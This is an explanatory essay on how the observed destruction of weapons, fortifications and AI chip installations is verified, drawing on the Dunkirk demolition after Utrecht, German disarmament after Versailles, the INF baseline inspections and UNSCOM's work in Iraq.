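# Observed Dismantling: Verifying the Destruction of Weapons, Military Facilities and Large Computing Installations

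## What an observed dismantling has to prove

Observed dismantling is the destruction or permanent disabling of a restricted item in the presence of people whom the owner does not control. The item may be a cannon, a missile, a fortress, a chemical weapons plant or, in some recent proposals, a data centre full of AI processors. The owner is usually a state that has accepted a limit or ban by treaty or had one imposed after a defeat. The people watching come from another party to the agreement or from a neutral body. An observer may have only the right to be present. Visitors whom the agreement also allows to count, measure or record are usually called inspectors.

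Observed dismantling is one part of verification. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations research institute UNIDIR and the London research centre VERTIC, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties comply with an agreement. Witnessed destruction is easily mistaken for the whole process because it is the part that gets photographed. The handbook warns that a state in breach may occasionally use the verification system itself to claim a "clean bill of health", and a well-staged demolition could serve that purpose.

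### Four claims

A state that says it has disarmed under observation is making four claims: the items it destroyed are what it says they are (identity), they are all the items it had (completeness), nobody can restore them (irreversibility), and it is not replacing them (non-replacement).

One of these claims can be false even when the others are true. An owner may destroy every gun it has and then buy more, or damage real guns so lightly that a workshop can repair them in a week.

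Irreversibility is a matter of degree, measured by how slow, expensive and difficult rearmament would be. The University of York, in an account of research on nuclear disarmament, credits this view to a 2011 study by David Cliff, Hassan Elbahtimy and Andreas Persbo. The most important threshold is the point at which restoring the destroyed item would be as hard as making a new one. Further cutting and crushing then adds little, because an owner who wanted the weapon back would simply build another. The value of a demolition therefore depends partly on how fast the owner can make or buy a replacement, which no one can learn by looking at the wreckage.

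Specialists in nuclear warheads drew the same distinctions long ago. AWE, Britain's nuclear weapons establishment, held in a study that parties to a future treaty would need high confidence both that warheads were being dismantled and that nobody was hiding warheads or producing them outside the agreed limits. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which has worked on the problem since 2014, began with dismantlement because it is among the hardest technical tasks. But its *Phase I Summary Report* describes the steps the group studied as one part of a broader set of dismantlement activities, themselves part of disarmament verification.

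### Ten guns and a barn

Suppose two feuding towns agree to give up their cannon. One town declares ten guns and has a smith saw each barrel into pieces in the market square while a delegation from the other town watches. The town has hidden two more guns in a barn outside the walls, and the delegation cannot discover them by watching the ten being destroyed.

In the square, the delegation can get direct evidence of identity by measuring the bores, scraping the metal to see that it is bronze and not painted wood, and comparing the marks on each barrel with the list. It can get direct evidence of irreversibility by watching the saw cut through the barrels and taking a piece of each one home.

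Watching the ten guns being destroyed gives the delegates no evidence about whether more are hidden in the barn, because the town would destroy the same ten in the same way whether or not it had others. A delegate who thought that morning that there was a one-in-three chance of a hidden stock should still think so that evening. The delegates also have no assurance that the town won't replace the guns, since the foundry that cast them is still standing and the delegation goes home at dusk.

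"Hardly at all" is fairer than "not at all", though. Suppose the founder numbered his barrels, and the ten in the square run from 1 to 12 with 7 and 9 missing. The delegation can then ask about the missing two. The town has also given up something of value by sawing up ten good guns, which it might have been unwilling to do if it planned to attack next spring. The delegation would have to leave the square to follow up either lead.

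UNIDIR and VERTIC hold that complete verifiability is neither achievable nor necessary, and that the test is a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to act on it. By that test, the two guns hidden in the barn matter more as the dismantling proceeds. They go from a sixth of the town's artillery before the ceremony to all of it afterwards, and if the other town has meanwhile destroyed its own guns, two may be enough to win. An agreement that looks safe while both sides are still well armed can therefore require much better knowledge of hidden stocks by the end.

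A total ban is also easier to verify than a limit. If the towns have agreed to keep no guns, any gun found is a violation. If each may keep two, a delegate who finds guns in the barn must still work out whether they are the permitted two. UNIDIR and VERTIC report that this reasoning encouraged the US and Soviet negotiators of the 1987 INF Treaty to ban a whole class of missiles rather than allow a few to remain.

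### Evidence from outside the square

The delegation's list is a declaration, the owner's formal statement of what it holds and where. The other side counts the destruction against it. Restricted items missing from the list are undeclared stock. Under some treaties, the parties accept each other's opening figures as given. Others provide for a baseline inspection, a visit to check the declaration before destruction begins. Without a declaration, observers can still count sawn barrels, but they have no total to compare the count with.

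When an item is stored far from where it will be destroyed, or when weeks pass before its destruction, inspectors also need a chain of custody, which is an unbroken record, kept with seals, cameras and escorts, that the item destroyed is the item declared. This protects against a switch along the way, but not against someone holding back an item that never entered the chain.

States rely heavily on national technical means, their own satellites and other remote sensors, to check compliance outside the declared sites without entering the other state's territory. UNIDIR and VERTIC add that the phrase is also a euphemism for everything a state's intelligence services can find out. Satellite images may well show a new foundry, but somebody has to go and look to find two guns under a barn roof. Many agreements therefore include challenge inspections, which are visits to investigate credible evidence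 of a breach. Such a visit can cover the barn if someone has a reason to name it and the standing to insist.

### Who does the watching

Agreements have used three kinds of observer. States may inspect each other. The agreement may create a new body, as the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 did with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Or the parties may give the task to an existing organisation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, checks the non-nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

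A rival's inspectors have good reason to search thoroughly, but they also have a motive to report a violation. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that governments find a neutral secretariat's findings harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Mutual visits would also be impossible to schedule among a hundred parties, which make 4,950 pairs. A common body serves states that have no satellites of their own, and its members share the cost. Mutual inspection follows what UNIDIR and VERTIC describe as a rule of reciprocity: each side would like to see everything the other has, but usually gets only as much access as it is willing to grant.

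Every kind of observer works under some restrictions. The inspected state can normally object to individual inspectors in advance, its officials usually accompany the team, and the agreement limits what equipment the inspectors can bring and what measurements they can take. They are "people whom the owner does not control" in the sense that they answer to someone else, but the owner still has a good deal of influence over what they see.

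The best count of which arrangements states have chosen comes from a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. The stated scope of *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* is arms control agreements since 1817, with a separate dataset of verified compliance mechanisms, the individual arrangements for checking that parties keep their obligations. About 60 people worked with these data at a two-day research sprint the centre held in April 2026. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), by another team at the sprint, covers the same 99 mechanisms but counts 31 agreements. Neither team explains the discrepancy.

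For each mechanism, the dataset gives the type of inspector and whether the agreement is bilateral or multilateral. It also gives the purpose of the check (initial, update, challenge or confirmation of completion) and whether inspectors have access to an area or to particular items. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) combines six features into a score of verification intensity, including the depth of access, the independence of the inspectors and whether inspections happen automatically or only on request.

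Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that bilateral treaties use mutual inspection 95% of the time, and that multilateral treaties use institutional inspectors, from either a new or an existing body, 47.4% of the time. Chennery and colleagues give the bilateral figure as 58 of 61 mechanisms, so it is a share of mechanisms rather than treaties, and a treaty with many separate inspection arrangements counts for more than a treaty with one. The other 38 mechanisms are multilateral. Chennery and colleagues' percentages imply that 20 of these rely on the parties inspecting each other, 10 on a body that the agreement created and 8 on an outside organisation. Mutual inspection is therefore slightly more common than institutional inspection even among multilateral mechanisms, but institutions do the inspecting in 18 of those 38, compared with only 3 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms.

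These are quick analyses of how states set up inspection. They don't show whether inspectors caught anyone, and they leave out the agreements that provide for no checking. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) found that 40% of all regulated weapons across the database's 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 had no oversight of any kind.

For the barn, the most interesting figures are those on challenges. Institutional bodies account for about a fifth of the 99 mechanisms but for 9 of the 13 that provide for a challenge. Chennery and colleagues also find that institutional inspectors tend to get access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other get deeper access to particular items. Proving completeness requires the wider access and the right to challenge. Close access to an item helps establish its identity and the irreversibility of its destruction, which watching already does well. Thirteen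 mechanisms is a small sample, however, and a right to challenge may go unused. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that formal challenges have historically not been invoked when the violator has a great power as its patron.

Pairs of rival states have relied on their satellites instead. The dataset contains ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means and seven that forbid concealment from them, and all seventeen are in bilateral agreements. The best-known pair, the United States and Russia, lost the last binding agreement that gave them a view of each other's strategic nuclear forces when New START expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga, 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*).

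### The same claims for computing hardware

The Uppsala teams were looking for lessons for a future treaty on artificial intelligence (AI). Proposals to destroy AI chips raise the same four claims about different objects. An AI chip is a processor built mainly to train or run AI models, such as a data-centre GPU (a type of processor first developed for graphics) or Google's TPU. Chips differ widely in computing capacity, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100 chip from the American firm NVIDIA, so a chip with twice that capacity counts as two. A computing installation is a data centre, or part of one, that holds a large number of connected AI chips.

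Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are physical assets, and so easier to place under verifiable controls than data or algorithms. This is a reason to inspect the chips even though the worry is about what people do with them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that one cluster of GPUs can train both medical models and cyberweapons, a difficulty that chemical inspectors largely avoid because sarin has no civilian use. An obligation to destroy a stated number of chips avoids some of that difficulty, since the inspector has to establish only that the hardware is gone, not what it was for. The drawback is that useful machines are destroyed along with dangerous ones.

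Completeness and non-replacement are both negative claims, that there are no other chips and that no new ones are arriving. Harack and colleagues list the uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the challenges of verifying AI agreements. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is more hopeful, concluding that with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties for AI would shrink to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. One of those preparations is a secure and affordable way to verify that hardware complies, "given inspection access". That is a large condition, because inspectors can only ask for access to a building that they have found or been told about.

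## Writing the obligation: Dunkirk in 1713 and Germany after 1919

Observers can demand only what the agreement entitles them to, and an owner who wants to avoid complying will search it closely for loopholes. The drafters of a dismantling clause must settle seven matters. They must identify the object, by naming particular works or describing a class of equipment, and set a standard of destruction, since "dismantle" can mean anything from removing the guns to levelling the site. They must set a deadline and specify the event that starts the clock. They must also decide who pays, who observes, what the observers may demand and whether the owner may ever rebuild.

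Two peace settlements show how much depends on these choices. In 1713, Britain and France dealt with the port of Dunkirk in a single paragraph, which covered five of the seven matters and did not mention observers. The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany in 1919, devoted 55 articles to disarmament and let inspectors go anywhere in the country. A great deal of destruction followed in both cases, but France continued what the settlement was meant to stop a few miles along the coast, and Germany did so in the Soviet Union.

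### Article 9 of the Treaty of Utrecht

Louis XIV had fortified Dunkirk as a safe base for Jean Bart and other corsairs, who raided foreign ships, and Britain wanted it gone. Britain and France made peace at Utrecht on 11 April 1713, or 31 March by the calendar England then used. In the English text, published in PrimaryDocuments.ca's *Treaty of Utrecht, 31 March-11 April 1713*, Article 9 contains the whole obligation.

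Louis had to destroy "all the fortifications of the city", the harbour, and "the sluices or moles which serve to cleanse the harbour". Including the sluices was shrewd, because a harbour on a sandy coast silts up unless somebody keeps flushing it, and the silt would help to keep the port closed. But the article contains no plan or inventory, so the scope of "all the fortifications" depends on the parties agreeing on what counts as one.

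The treaty set a separate standard for each object, requiring Louis to raze the fortifications, fill up the harbour and level the sluices. These verbs are useful because they describe a finished state that a visitor can check by eye. They are clearer for a wall than for a harbour, because the drafters did not specify how high the fill had to come or how far along the channel it had to run.

The deadline was five months from the signing of the peace, with two months for the fortifications facing the sea and three for those facing the land, "together with the said banks". Since the two periods add up to five months, the seaward works were probably to be demolished first. That order suited Britain, because if France stopped halfway, the works that sheltered the corsairs would already be down. An earlier peace text in the National Library of Scotland, apparently the failed preliminaries of 1709,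 instead required half the fortifications to be razed and half the harbour to be filled by a first date. It is hard to measure whether a harbour is half filled, and ships may still be able to use it.

The article's last sentence undermines this timetable. It allowed France to wait until it had received everything due to it as an equivalent for Dunkirk before beginning demolition. This protected Louis against wrecking his port and getting nothing in return, but the five months ran from the signature, whether or not others had handed over the equivalent. If the handover had taken six months, the deadline would have passed before France had to begin.

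The king had to pay for the demolition himself. The article has no provision for supervision or its cost. It permanently bans repair of "the said fortifications, harbour, moles or sluices", and most of the later trouble came from the word "said".

### The commissaries on the spot

Britain supplied the missing observers itself. According to *Secretaries of State*, the National Archives' catalogue description of the British State Papers on Dunkirk from 1712 to 1744, Brigadier John Hill commanded the troops who held the town as security for the treaty. He also served as a commissary, an official charged with seeing that the demolition took place, alongside the commandant of the garrison, the governor of the citadel and the chief engineer, John Armstrong. The first observers at Dunkirk therefore belonged to an occupying force, which gave them much more leverage than a visiting inspector would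 have had.

The work still went slowly. Five months from the signature ended in September 1713, and by then Dunkirk was being publicly debated in London. Steele urged the demolition that year in *The importance of Dunkirk consider'd*, and Defoe examined the state of the affair in *Reasons concerning the immediate demolishing of Dunkirk*.

On 30 August 1714, almost a year after the deadline, the English commissioners wrote from Dunkirk to the French official Le Blanc to demand the destruction of all the fortifications. The National Archives catalogues their demand and the French reply as *Folio 60*. Either some works were still standing or the two sides disagreed about which works France had promised to destroy. The treaty offered no way to settle such a disagreement because it neither listed the works nor named anyone to rule on disputes.

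The French also had complaints. The National Archives' *Folio 114* describes a memorial in French, probably from 1714, about the commissaries' "pointless demands", the delay in withdrawing English troops and unworkable proposals for "releasing the waters from the countryside". The complaint about the waters deserves some sympathy, because the land behind Dunkirk is low and has to drain to the sea. If Britain insisted on a filled harbour and levelled sluices, someone had to provide another outlet, and the drafters had not thought about this.

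### Mardyck

France made a new channel and harbour at Mardyck, just west of Dunkirk. The National Archives' description calls this an attempt to circumvent the treaty, which seems right given that the British had bargained for no corsair base on that stretch of coast. But the treaty banned only the repair of "the said" works, and a new channel a few miles away was not a repair. The channel could also pass for drainage, because one large enough to drain the countryside would also be large enough for ships. France could therefore claim to have followed every word of Article 9 while replacing what it had destroyed.

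Closing the gap took another treaty. Article 4 of the defensive alliance concluded at The Hague in January 1717 named the new harbour at Mardyck as well as the old one at Dunkirk. The National Archives' description mentions only Britain and the United Provinces as parties, and presents the article as a British undertaking to do everything possible to destroy both harbours. The title of the edition printed in Paris, *Traité d'alliance defensive, entre la France, l'Angleterre, et la Hollande* (Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek), lists France first among the three signatories. France, which owned the works, had therefore joined the agreement, and this helps to explain why things now moved quickly.

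This time Britain appointed commissaries explicitly as inspectors and "eye witnesses". Armstrong returned, joined by Jacob Acworth, the Surveyor of the Navy, with the engineer Thomas Lascelles as a substitute. An engineer and a naval surveyor were a sensible pair to judge whether the harbour was still usable. By July 1717, six months after the treaty, the destruction at Mardyck was under way.

France kept trying to regain a harbour, usually at a slightly different spot. In 1719 British intelligence reported that the French planned works at the Bergues sluice to reopen a link with the old harbour. The French later deepened the Mardyck canal, and in 1738 they were building a port at Gravelines, farther down the coast. Joseph Day, a British engineer with no formal commission, stayed on to report all this to London. The Royal Collection Trust's plan *Dunkirk, 1743* shows the outlines of the old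 walls, still down after thirty years, and an entrenched camp that the French were considering around the town on a different line.

The peace of 1763 brought another round of demolition. Records of it fill much of The National Archives' *Secretary of State, Southern Department, and Ordnance Office, Military Branch*, a 22-volume series with papers up to 1777. British engineers were still reporting on the work in 1766, according to The National Archives' *Copy of a Report of the British Engineers*. The peace of 1783 ended the restrictions after seventy years, but the fortress was not restored at once. The Freemasons' Magazine described the works as ruinous in August 1793, when an allied army was approaching.

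As destruction, then, Article 9 was eventually a success. Preventing replacement took a succession of treaties and a resident engineer for decades.

### Germany after 1919

The disarmament of Germany was much larger in scope. The Treaty of Versailles defined most of what had to be destroyed by setting a ceiling for each kind of weapon and requiring Germany to surrender everything above it. The ceilings included 84,000 rifles, 18,000 carbines and 1,926 machine guns (*Table No. 3.—Maximum stocks authorised*, Office of the Historian, US State Department). A ceiling is easy to write down, but the amount to destroy depends on how much the owner had to begin with, and the Allies and Germany never agreed on that. The drafters also left "war material" undefined. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, reports that inspectors had to decide case by case whether items such as sporting rifles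 counted.

The drafting for fortresses near the Rhine was tighter than at Utrecht. The Office of the Historian's *Chapter IV.—Fortifications (Art. 180)* prints the final text beside the draft of 7 May 1919. The draft allowed three months to disarm and dismantle the works. The final version gave Germany two months to disarm those in territory that Allied troops did not occupy, and four more to dismantle them. Removing the guns first makes a fortress harmless early and leaves the slower demolition for later. The treaty also forbade "any new fortification, whatever its nature and importance" throughout the zone, which ran to a line fifty kilometres east of the river. This ruled out building a replacement a few miles away as well as repairing the old fortress.

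The Office of the Historian's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)* sets out the rules for observers. Germany carried out the destruction and supplied all the labour and materials, under the supervision of three commissions for land, sea and air. Germany notified the land commission, the Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control, where German stocks and arms factories were. The commission chose the delivery points, took delivery of the surplus and watched the destruction. Its members could go to "any point whatever in German territory" as often as they thought desirable, and Germany had to hand over any document they considered necessary.

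When the owner does the work, the observers do not need to bring their own demolition crews, and the owner is responsible for the result. The owner can also set the pace. Tanner contrasts this arrangement with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where United Nations inspectors carried out the disarmament measures themselves.

Germany also paid for the commissions. The State Department's notes put their upkeep at about 28.8 million gold marks in total, including 21.8 million for the military commission. Tanner gives more than 38 million by 1924, and nobody seems to have reconciled the two figures. The resentment is better documented than the total cost. Time's *Momentous Transition* described Allied officers living well at German expense, each with a car and a German chauffeur.

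### The commission at work

Inspections began in September 1919, before the treaty took effect, at Germany's request. Tanner puts the inspecting staff at about 400 Allied officers, with another 1,000 people in support, drawn from France, Britain, Italy, Belgium and Japan. His organisation chart lists 291 officers, 88 interpreters and 654 inspectors, and other accounts give from 200 to 337 officers or inspectors. The numbers presumably changed over seven years. The commission made 33,381 visits in 39½ months of actual inspection, or about 28 a day.

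It missed the treaty's deadline of 31 March 1920 by a wide margin. Tanner blames the American refusal to join, an attempted coup and fighting in the Ruhr, and a German slowdown meant to wear the Allies down until they softened the terms. Destruction could also lag behind surrender. A British official letter from about 1920, in the History Commons collection, refers to a large amount of surrendered material still waiting to be destroyed. In 1921 an Allied ultimatum threatening to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, finally brought progress, and by that autumn Germany had met most of the terms.

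By the spring of 1922, according to a *New York Times* count that Tanner quotes, Germany had destroyed 5,855,000 rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns, 35.7 million loaded shells and mines, and 13,383 aeroplanes. That is about 57 rifles and carbines for each one the treaty allowed. A press report from the commission's last day, in New Zealand's newspaper archive Papers Past, lists 50,000 guns, 100,000 machine guns and over 14,000 aeroplanes. TribLive's *What arms inspections wrought*, a much later newspaper commentary, gives 33,384 cannon and 87,240 machine guns. The figures may cover different items and periods. All the counts are large, but the share of the German stock they represent is unknown.

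Inspectors found 600 concealed barrels for 105 mm guns in a single plant in Saxony. The commission paid informers up to 2.5% of the value of what they helped uncover, to a maximum of 10,000 marks, with money that Germany had to advance. It claimed 20 million denunciations, which is hard to believe in a country of some 60 million people. Crowds stoned Allied officers' cars at Ingolstadt and Passau in 1924. The Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925) summarised the commission's charges of resistance, obstruction and concealment, including the secret possession of surplus arms.

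Even the broad right of access led to a dispute over wording. German officials argued that a right to visit "as often as" the inspectors wished did not let them stay permanently in a private factory. Marshal Foch, the French head of the Allied committee that oversaw the commission, overruled them, and eight officers moved into the arms works in Essen. Foch could do this because the Allies had won the war, and an observer without military backing might well have lost the dispute.

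The Allies also disagreed among themselves. French members held four of the commission's nine votes, and it decided by majority vote until 1923, when the Allied ambassadors required unanimity. This gave Britain a veto, and the work slowed considerably. That year France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr over unpaid reparations rather than arms. Germany answered with passive resistance, and inspections stopped for almost two years.

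### Withdrawal and verdicts

When the inspectors returned, they carried out a general inspection of more than 2,000 sites over five months and found that Germany had complied in 95% of cases. That figure gives every case the same weight. The Allies' main complaints were that the General Staff still existed, that the police were still too heavily armed, that irregular forces were training and that too few arms factories had converted to civilian work. Most of these were ways to rebuild an army, so the other 5% of cases may have mattered more than their number suggests. Germany admitted some defaults but called them too minor to justify further supervision, while the Allies thought them serious enough to delay their troops' departure from the Rhineland.

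Nobody had defined in writing when the commission's task would be complete. In February 1926 the British Foreign Secretary, Austen Chamberlain, could tell the House of Commons only that the commission would leave when it had brought its task to "a satisfactory conclusion" (Hansard 1926). By then politics mattered more than the inspection. Germany had signed the Locarno Pact with its former enemies in December 1925, and it joined the League of Nations in September 1926. A protocol of 12 December 1926 set the commission's withdrawal for 31 January 1927.

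One of the last disputes was over a loosely worded sentence in Article 180 that kept Germany's eastern and southern fortifications in their "existing state". Under a compromise reached on the commission's final day, Germany would destroy works at Küstrin, Glogau and Königsberg but keep certain others, according to Papers Past's *Historic Scene*. Hansard (1927) records that Allied experts later found the dismantling in the east completely satisfactory. Some experts stayed in Germany after the commission left, but they had no right to inspect sites and were gone by 1930.

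Germany had meanwhile moved its most serious violations abroad. Under secret arrangements with the Red Army, it worked on tanks and artillery at Kazan and poison gas at Saratov, and trained pilots at Lipetsk. Unlike the port at Mardyck, this was a plain breach of the treaty, but the inspectors could not check it because their right to go anywhere ended at the German border. The Allies withdrew the commission despite allegations about the programme that the *Manchester Guardian* had published only days before they agreed to the withdrawal.

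Writers on the commission disagree about how much this cheating mattered. Brigadier Morgan, a British member, claimed that the Allies knew of violations but gave up inspection to secure the Locarno treaties. Tanner doubts that German evasion in the 1920s contributed much to the army of the late 1930s. He argues that historians have exaggerated the importance of the secretly trained reserve, since even at full mobilisation it would have been smaller than the French active army and would have had no heavy weapons. He takes the hidden research and testing more seriously, and he thinks the humiliation of foreign inspection did more political harm than the disarmament did good. In 1933, General Wilhelm Groener blamed the ban on conscription for driving young Germans into paramilitary groups, including the Nazis.

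Tanner's point about heavy weapons supports the commission more than he intends. A secret army without artillery is roughly what one would expect if the commission destroyed weapons thoroughly but had weak control over training and research. The supervised destruction seems to have worked, and Germany rearmed openly in the 1930s, after the inspectors had left.

### A drafting checklist

- Attach an inventory or a marked plan of what is to go. "All the fortifications" and "war material" both left the parties arguing afterwards about what they had agreed.
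- Describe the finished state, as Article 9 did with its razed walls and filled harbour. Weapons need a more exact rule for each type, including where to cut.
- Put the most dangerous part first and divide the work by place or by stage. If the owner is owed something beforehand, start the clock when it arrives.
- Charge the owner for the demolition. Charging it for the inspectors as well, as at Versailles, saves the other side money but gives the owner a grievance to use against them.
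- Name the observers and spell out their rights, including whether they may stay at a site. Britain had to improvise at Dunkirk, and even the Versailles right of access needed Foch to settle its meaning.
- Ban the function throughout an area instead of banning repairs to the old structure, and provide for checks on work abroad. The second part is much harder, because it needs the consent of other states.
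- Where destruction removes something civilians need, such as drainage, agree on the substitute and its maximum size in advance.
- Define completion and name who certifies it. Keep some leverage until then, whether a garrison, a payment or a reciprocal step, and decide who will monitor the site afterwards.

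## Counting what exists before anything is destroyed

The Allied commission in Germany never had an agreed total to compare with its counts of destroyed rifles. At first only the owner can supply such a total, so inspectors start with a document written by the party they suspect.

Inspectors can test such a document against a simple balance:

stock now = made + bought − used − lost − given away − destroyed

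A declaration gives the left-hand side of the equation. Evidence for the right-hand side comes from other sources, such as factory logs, suppliers' invoices and army returns. An owner who hides a hundred shells must also falsify at least one term on the right-hand side so that the two sides match.

### What a declaration contains

The American and Soviet declarations under the INF Treaty are a good model. The treaty abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. As Richter explains in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the two sides exchanged figures for a single day, 1 November 1987. The figures covered each type of missile, whether deployed or in store, and launchers, training missiles and support equipment. Both sides also listed the bases, depots, repair shops and test ranges where these were located. The Soviet Union declared 1,836 missiles and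 the United States 859.

The counts must all describe the same day because missiles can be moved, and an owner could otherwise truthfully report each depot on a day when it was empty. The first update, a month after the treaty took effect in June 1988, changed the totals to 1,846 and 846. After that, each side sent a full update every six months and reported each transfer of missiles within 48 hours of completing it.

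If inspectors only count missiles, an owner can show them the same one at two sites. Serial numbers make this harder, and New START, the later treaty on strategic arms, gave every missile and heavy bomber its own identifier. Inspectors can also use serial numbers to estimate roughly how many items the owner made. If they see k items and the highest number among them is m, a standard estimate of the total is m + m/k − 1. For the ten cannon in the market square, numbered up to 12, that gives 12.2, close to the true total of 12. Allied economists used similar methods to estimate German tank output in the Second World War, and came much closer than conventional intelligence did. The method assumes consecutive numbers and a random sample, so an owner can defeat it by hiding the newest guns.

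Production records are harder to fake than a list drawn up for inspectors, because many people kept them for other reasons. A false output figure may not match the payroll, the electricity bill or a foreign supplier's order book. Interviews help inspectors find such discrepancies and learn which have innocent causes. They work best when inspectors can question people separately, without an official listening.

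### The baseline inspection

The INF parties had 60 days, from 1 July to 29 August 1988, to check each other's figures on the ground. American teams carried out 129 inspections and Soviet teams 31. The inspection protocol, published online by the Federation of American Scientists, regulates these visits almost hour by hour.

A team of up to ten inspectors landed at an agreed airport and, between four and 48 hours later, named the site it wanted to see. Within an hour of hearing the name, the host had to stop missiles and launchers from leaving the site, and within nine hours it had to get the inspectors there. On arrival, the escort told the team leader how many restricted items were present and handed over a diagram showing where they were. The inspectors then had 24 hours to check these declarations, or up to 32 if the escort agreed.

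Inspectors could enter any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item, but could examine a missile only from the outside, by eye and with a tape measure. If the host said a large container held no missile, they could weigh it or look inside. The escort took any photographs with the inspectors' instant cameras, which made duplicate prints so that each side could keep one. Someone from each side signed every measurement. Anything still unexplained at the end went into the report, and the inspectors' governments judged whether the other side had complied.

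Special teams also measured and weighed the different missile types at the elimination sites. Both sides used these measurements as the standard in all later inspections, so the baseline helped them identify missiles as well as count them.

Richter reports that the visits generally confirmed the declarations. But the protocol used the site boundaries given in the declaration, so inspectors could search every shed at a listed depot and still have no right to enter a barn across the road. The baseline visits also left out missile production plants.

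### How many to open

Counting crates is not enough if the owner has filled some of them with dummies and kept the real weapons. Opening every munition may be slow, and with chemical shells it is dangerous. Inspectors can instead open a random sample. Their chance of catching the fraud is

P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

Here N is the number of items presented, D is the number of those that are false, n is the number that the inspectors open, and P is the probability that they find at least one false item. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that every item opened is genuine.

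Suppose a state presents 1,000 munitions, of which 10 are dummies. The first one opened is genuine with probability 990/1,000, the second (if the first was genuine) with probability 989/999, and so on. Inspectors must open 258 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. The number to open is approximately n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of munitions presented, D is the number of dummies, and β is the acceptable chance of missing every dummy. In this example β is 0.05, and the formula gives 259.

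The answer depends heavily on D, which the inspectors don't know. They would need to open only 29 munitions to catch a large-scale fraud with 100 dummies, but 950 to catch a single substitution. Before choosing n, the parties have to decide how many missing weapons would matter, which is a military judgement. Missing 1% of artillery shells may be tolerable, but 1% of a large nuclear arsenal could destroy several cities.

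If the parties care about the percentage of dummies, a larger stock adds little work. With 100 dummies among 10,000 munitions, inspectors need to open about 294. The formula also assumes that the inspectors choose the items themselves and that their test never misses a dummy. If the test recognises only four dummies in five, opening 258 of the original 1,000 munitions gives roughly a 90% chance of finding at least one.

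Even a perfect sample covers only what the owner presented. If inspectors opened all 1,000 munitions, they would still not find others in a tunnel, just as watching the saw did not reveal the guns in the barn.

### Iraq destroys its own evidence

The United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991, after the Gulf War. It required Iraq to accept the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless, under international supervision" of all its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and the factories for all of these weapons. Iraq had 15 days to declare the locations, amounts and types of what it held. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the declared sites and any others it named, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear material. The Council would not end its embargo on Iraqi exports, including oil,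 until this work was complete.

In April 1991 Iraq declared some chemical weapons and about 50 missiles, and denied having a biological weapons programme. That summer it secretly destroyed much of what it had left out. In March 1992 it told UNSCOM about the destruction, put the number of missiles at 89 (later revised to 85), and admitted to undeclared chemical weapons. The resolution required international supervision and no inspector had been present, so the destruction was a breach even if Iraq's account was entirely true.

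UNSCOM then spent years trying to complete the balance. It did best with missiles, because Iraq had imported 819 Scud-type missiles from the Soviet Union and the inspectors could start from a total that did not depend on Iraq's word. In the wreckage, they found remains of 83 of the 85 missiles that Iraq said it had destroyed in secret, and they eventually accounted for 817 of the 819 imported.

Biological agents offered no such starting point, because an owner can grow more of them from a small culture. Purchases can at least show roughly how much an owner could have grown. UNSCOM learned from suppliers that Iraq had bought tens of tonnes of growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted to an offensive programme. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected the next month. Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with biological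 agents, and led inspectors to hundreds of thousands of pages of documents at a chicken farm. It said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed all of it in the summer of 1991. The inspectors could not confirm either claim.

The figures for weapons used in war were no more reliable. Iraq declared that it had used about 19,500 chemical bombs in the 1980s, but an Iraqi air force document listed only about 13,000 dropped between 1983 and 1988. The difference of 6,500 could have been a clerical error or a hidden stock holding perhaps 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

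By March 2003 Iraq was digging up bomb fragments to support its account of what it had destroyed. Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, told the Security Council that the excavation might establish how many bombs Iraq had destroyed at that site, but that inspectors would still have to find out how many it had made. He raised the same objection to Iraq's proposal to measure the anthrax it said it had poured away. The most likely place to measure was Al Hakam, the biological weapons plant that Iraq had demolished under UN supervision in 1996. Even a perfect measurement there would not have shown how much anthrax Iraq had produced. The United States and its allies invaded later that month, citing the unaccounted-for weapons among their reasons.

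The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, published its main findings in 2004. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed producing chemical munitions, and no evidence that it had kept any Scud-type missiles. Iraq also appeared to have destroyed its undeclared biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and had probably destroyed its remaining bulk biological agent, but the group lacked the evidence to document this fully. The group believed that Saddam Hussein had wanted to be able to restart his programmes once sanctions ended.

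Even with free access to the country and many of the scientists in custody, investigators could not complete the account. The group attributed part of the anthrax puzzle to Iraqi scientists who had dumped deactivated anthrax within sight of a presidential palace and were too frightened of Saddam to admit it. American troops also kept finding chemical munitions from before 1991, roughly 5,000 by 2011 according to a *New York Times* investigation. Many were corroded, and an Iraqi official could easily have left them off a list without knowing they existed.

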